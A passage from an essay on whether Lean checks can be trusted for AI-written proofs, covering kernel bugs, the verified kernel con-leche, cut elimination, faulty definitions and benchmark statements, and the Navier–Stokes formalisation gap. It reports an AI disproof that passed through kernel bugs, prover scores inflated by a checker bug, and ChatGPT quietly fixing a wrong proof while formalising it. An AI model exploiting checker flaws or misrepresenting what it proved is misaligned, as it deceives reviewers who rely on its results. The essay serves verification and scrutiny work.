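A week-old version of nanoda, a separate Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, had also accepted the disproof. It checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it accept the expression there. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and the current version of nanoda no longer had it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report.

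Two independent checkers therefore protect less than they may seem to, because someone who knows a bug in each can build one proof that exploits both, even if the bugs are unrelated. Checkers that share a design can also share a bug. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its treatment of data types follows the official one. Independent checkers still help. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught every mistake the AI found.

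Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, but a prover can benefit from a bug without looking for one. Before version 4.20.0, one Lean command could report success even though the kernel had never accepted the theorem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) found in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

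### A checker with a proof of its own

After the Collatz episode, the Lean developers added four more kernels to the standard distribution, and users can now recheck a project against all of them with one command. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it works. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's supervision.

The proof shows that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so no such collection can contain a proof of False. If con-leche had left out a check, as the official kernel did, and this had made False provable, the theorem would have been false and Claude could not have proved it.

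De Moura lists what a reader still has to trust:

- The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche.
- The proof assumes that set theory is consistent.
- The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program may have bugs, and so may the library it uses for large numbers.

Some assumption like the one about set theory is unavoidable. Without it, Lean would in effect prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this strength. To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Two different compilers are unlikely to have the same bug.

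Con-leche checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. On the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests and compares Lean checkers, con-leche takes 17.0 minutes of total processor time to check mathlib, compared with 33.7 for the official kernel. It gives no wrong answers there, but it declines nine of the 247 tests that have a correct answer. Nine of the 36 checkers on the site accept at least one invalid proof.

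The largest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland (2026) recorded the checks as they finished in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads, while nanoda took almost 28 minutes on 80. The older con-leche that came with Lean at the time didn't support one of the data types, and it had failed safely by declining the proof.

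### Would a smaller calculus have avoided the bug?

A checker for first-order sequent proofs could not have had the bug behind the Collatz disproof, because the sequent calculus has no data type declarations. Such checkers can also be tiny. For example, Libal and Volpe's kernel for modal provers has 93 lines.

But the protection comes from leaving out data types, not cut. A checker needs only one more pattern to support cut. A cut-free calculus with Lean's data types would still need the check that was missing from the kernel. A programmer can also make mistakes when implementing a small calculus, such as forgetting the freshness condition of the ∀ right rule.

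Leaving out data types also has drawbacks. Lean uses them to define numbers and lists, and it derives induction from the definitions. In a first-order calculus, we would have to state the facts about numbers and lists as axioms, and a mistake in an axiom does as much harm as a mistake in the checker. The proof would also have to spell out calculations that Lean's kernel carries out without recording the steps, such as 123 × 456.

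Before con-leche, Breitner tried something similar with an experimental checker that justified each of its steps in a small logical system for set theory, so that a reader would have to trust only that system. The checker handled a large part of mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, even though it didn't have to remove lemmas. If we banned cuts as well, some mathlib proofs would be impossible to write out in tree form. A verified kernel rules out the same kind of bug and still accepts ordinary Lean proofs.

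### Theories that prove their own consistency

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The first, propositional extensionality, makes equivalent propositions equal, as Boolean extensionality does in Church's type theory. The second is choice, and the third lets us build new types in which equivalent objects count as equal.

Cut elimination doesn't make such axioms any safer. In a sequent proof, they stand on the left of the goal, and they are still there when the cuts are gone. If they contradict one another, we can prove any goal G without a cut:

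| Line | Sequent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p ⊢ p | initial sequent |
| 2 | ¬p, p ⊢ | ¬ left, from 1 |
| 3 | ¬p, p ⊢ G | weakening, from 2 |

Every formula here is a subformula of the last line. Cut elimination can remove an axiom only if the proof used it for an unnecessary detour, as with the law of excluded middle in the earlier example about the moon.

The best argument for cut-free proofs comes from the logician Dan Willard, who constructed theories of arithmetic weak enough to escape Gödel's theorem and prove a version of their own consistency. Each theory proves that no tableau proof, which uses no cuts, derives a contradiction from its axioms. Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay showed that theories like these can't prove the same about proofs with unrestricted cuts.

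Willard's theories can rule out a cut-free proof of a contradiction and still be unable to rule out one with cuts. A theory that proves Gentzen's theorem can infer the second from the first, because the theorem turns any proof of a contradiction into a cut-free one. But the cut-free proof can be larger by a tower of exponentials, so to prove the theorem, a theory has to prove that such large numbers exist. Willard's theories are too weak for that.

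Willard's theories prove their own consistency in one step, by citing an added axiom stating, roughly, "there is no tableau proof of a contradiction from these axioms, including this one". Anyone can add such an axiom to a theory, but adding it to a stronger theory produces a contradiction, by Gödel's argument. Willard showed that these particular theories remain consistent. That proof uses reasoning from outside the theories, so a reader who doubts their axioms gets little reassurance from the extra one.

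The theories must also omit much of ordinary arithmetic. They can prove that any two numbers have a sum but not that they have a product. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, recalls that two of the theories would lose their special status if we added this fact about products. This is roughly because multiplication makes numbers grow too fast. Doubling a number adds one binary digit, but squaring it doubles the number of digits. With products, a short proof can therefore reach numbers large enough to encode proofs far longer than itself, and Gödel's argument applies again.

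Whether a theory can prove its own consistency can depend even on which cut-free method is used. Willard describes a set of axioms, Ax-3, and no consistent extension of it proves its own consistency for tableau proofs. But one extension does prove its own consistency for Herbrand-style proofs, which use instances of the axioms. Proofs of the two kinds can differ exponentially in length, so ruling out contradictions of one kind doesn't automatically rule out the other.

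These results give a reader who wants to assume almost nothing about numbers a reason to prefer cut-free proofs. They help little with the Riemann hypothesis or most of mathlib, which need multiplication from the start.

### Definitions

A proof can be correct and still mislead the reader because of a definition. Suppose a language model copies the earlier definition of a prime from Lean's home page but writes ≤ instead of <:

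1<n ∧ ∀k (1<k → (k≤n → ¬(k∣n)))

No number satisfies this definition, because every number divides itself. We can now "prove" that every prime is even. If n is prime in this sense, taking k = n gives a contradiction, since n≤n and n∣n. Anything follows from a contradiction, including that n is even. The proof needs no lemma and uses only instances of the definition's parts, so a subformula check would find nothing unusual.

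Mathlib reduces this risk because many people use its definitions. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts more than 100,000 definitions and over 700 contributors. Machine-written projects often introduce their own definitions instead. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, examined ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs total 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, so someone who reads only the statements has 379 times less to read. But the statements contain 218 new definitions, and according to OpenAI's records, only AI agents had reviewed the project.

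One of the ten results is a claimed counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes, and its statement is 223 lines long. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that the right reader could read those lines in an afternoon but would need days to confirm what they mean, because that requires knowing both Lean and a specialised branch of analysis. Four weeks after publication, people were still arguing about whether the result was really a counterexample to the conjecture.

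Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can settle such questions even in principle. A program can compare a formal statement only with another formal statement, and someone has to judge whether the second statement has the intended meaning. This is right, but people don't have to repeat this judgement for every proof. If experts have already agreed on a definition, a program can confirm that a new theorem uses it.

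### Four questions about a Lean proof

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, suggests asking four questions before believing that Lean has confirmed an AI-written theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them for Alpöge's proof:

| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the theorem in words? | It is mathlib's own statement, which experts had already examined. |
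| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two programs compared the theorem with a separate file that relies only on mathlib. |
| Is the proof valid? | The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted it. |

Cut elimination bears only on the last question, which the checkers had already answered with the lemmas in place.

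The first question isn't always easy to answer. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the Lean statement means, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who had checked them carefully. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. For one famous conjecture in algebra, the code proves only a corollary.

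*Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, recommends treating unreviewed AI-written proofs as if someone had written them to deceive. The recommended tool, comparator, takes the statement from a file the reader trusts and checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement.

### A wrong goal has wrong subformulas

Buzzard gives this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, where the variables range over the natural numbers:

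∀a ∀b ∀c ∀n (n≥3 → aⁿ+bⁿ ≠ cⁿ)

It is false. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³+0³ = 0³. The statement should require a, b and c to be positive.

A checker for cut-free certificates can't detect the omission, because its input doesn't include the theorem the author had in mind. It lists the subformulas of the goal and compares the rest of the certificate with this list. The missing condition a>0 isn't on the list, so a certificate that uses only subformulas of the goal can't contain it.

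The mistake in this example does show up indirectly, because the faulty version is false and a consistent system cannot prove it, however long a prover searches. Buzzard applies the same reasoning in reverse, arguing that the best evidence that Axiom stated the classification theorem correctly is that its system proved it. But a proof doesn't rule out the many mistakes that make a statement easier to prove rather than false.

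Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for both kinds of mistake in five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers. They ran automatic checks on 13 versions of the collections, with 10,318 problems, many of them duplicates. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. Most are only reasons to look more closely, but 398 came with evidence that a program could confirm, such as a counterexample.

Some of the mistakes they found, or warn about, are easy to overlook:

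| Mistake | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's arithmetic differs from ordinary arithmetic | for natural numbers, 2−3 = 0, so (2−3)+3 is 3 and not 2 | can make a true statement false |
| Contradictory assumptions | a problem assumed that something was not periodic, but Lean's definition made everything periodic | anything follows |
| A missing part | a problem asked for an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but the Lean version had only the inequality | the problem becomes easier |
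| A statement declared as an axiom | 199 findings in one collection, ProverBench | a prover can simply cite it |

Mistakes in the formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 problems whose Lean statements were unprovable. After they corrected the statements, one prover's score rose from zero to three and another's from zero to two. In another collection, ProofNet, some statements were weaker than the original exercises, and scores fell when the provers were given corrected versions.

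Lemmas outside the goal can help expose such mistakes. An author who tried to prove that 7 is prime using the faulty definition of "prime" would fail and might discover why. "7 is prime" is not a subformula of "every prime is even" as long as we leave the definition folded, so a strict certificate for the theorem could not include this test. The author would have to state it as a separate theorem.

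### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

A correct Lean proof of the right statement may not confirm the proof that people read. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can "blow up", meaning they stop being smooth after a finite time. It also published a formal version in Lean. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds that they differ.

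Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³−x²−x+1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof used the incorrect factorisation (x−1)(x+1)². ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x−1)²(x+1), but the original argument is still wrong.

They found two similar differences in the Navier–Stokes proof:

- One lemma bounds the first m derivatives of a function in terms of the derivatives of another. The paper needs derivatives up to order m+4, while the closest Lean theorem needs them up to order m+5 and is therefore weaker.
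- Another lemma limits the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region. Lean proves a different bound by a different method, and the paper's bound doesn't follow from it.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. They object to using the code as evidence for the paper's intermediate steps. The objection matters to mathematicians who want to understand the argument or use its lemmas elsewhere.

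They also prove that no program, even one that could solve the halting problem, can always decide whether a written claim has a faithful translation. Their example defines a number as the smallest one with a certain property, and no program can tell in every case whether such a number exists. If none exists, Lean's usual function for the smallest number returns 0, so a meaningless claim can turn into a provable one. The result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent careful readers from checking a particular paper.

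Cut elimination would make that check harder. Bastounis and colleagues could compare the two arguments because the Lean code states its lemmas as separate theorems. A cut-free version would instead repeat each lemma's proof wherever the lemma is used, adapted to that case, so there would be no general statement to compare with the one in the paper.
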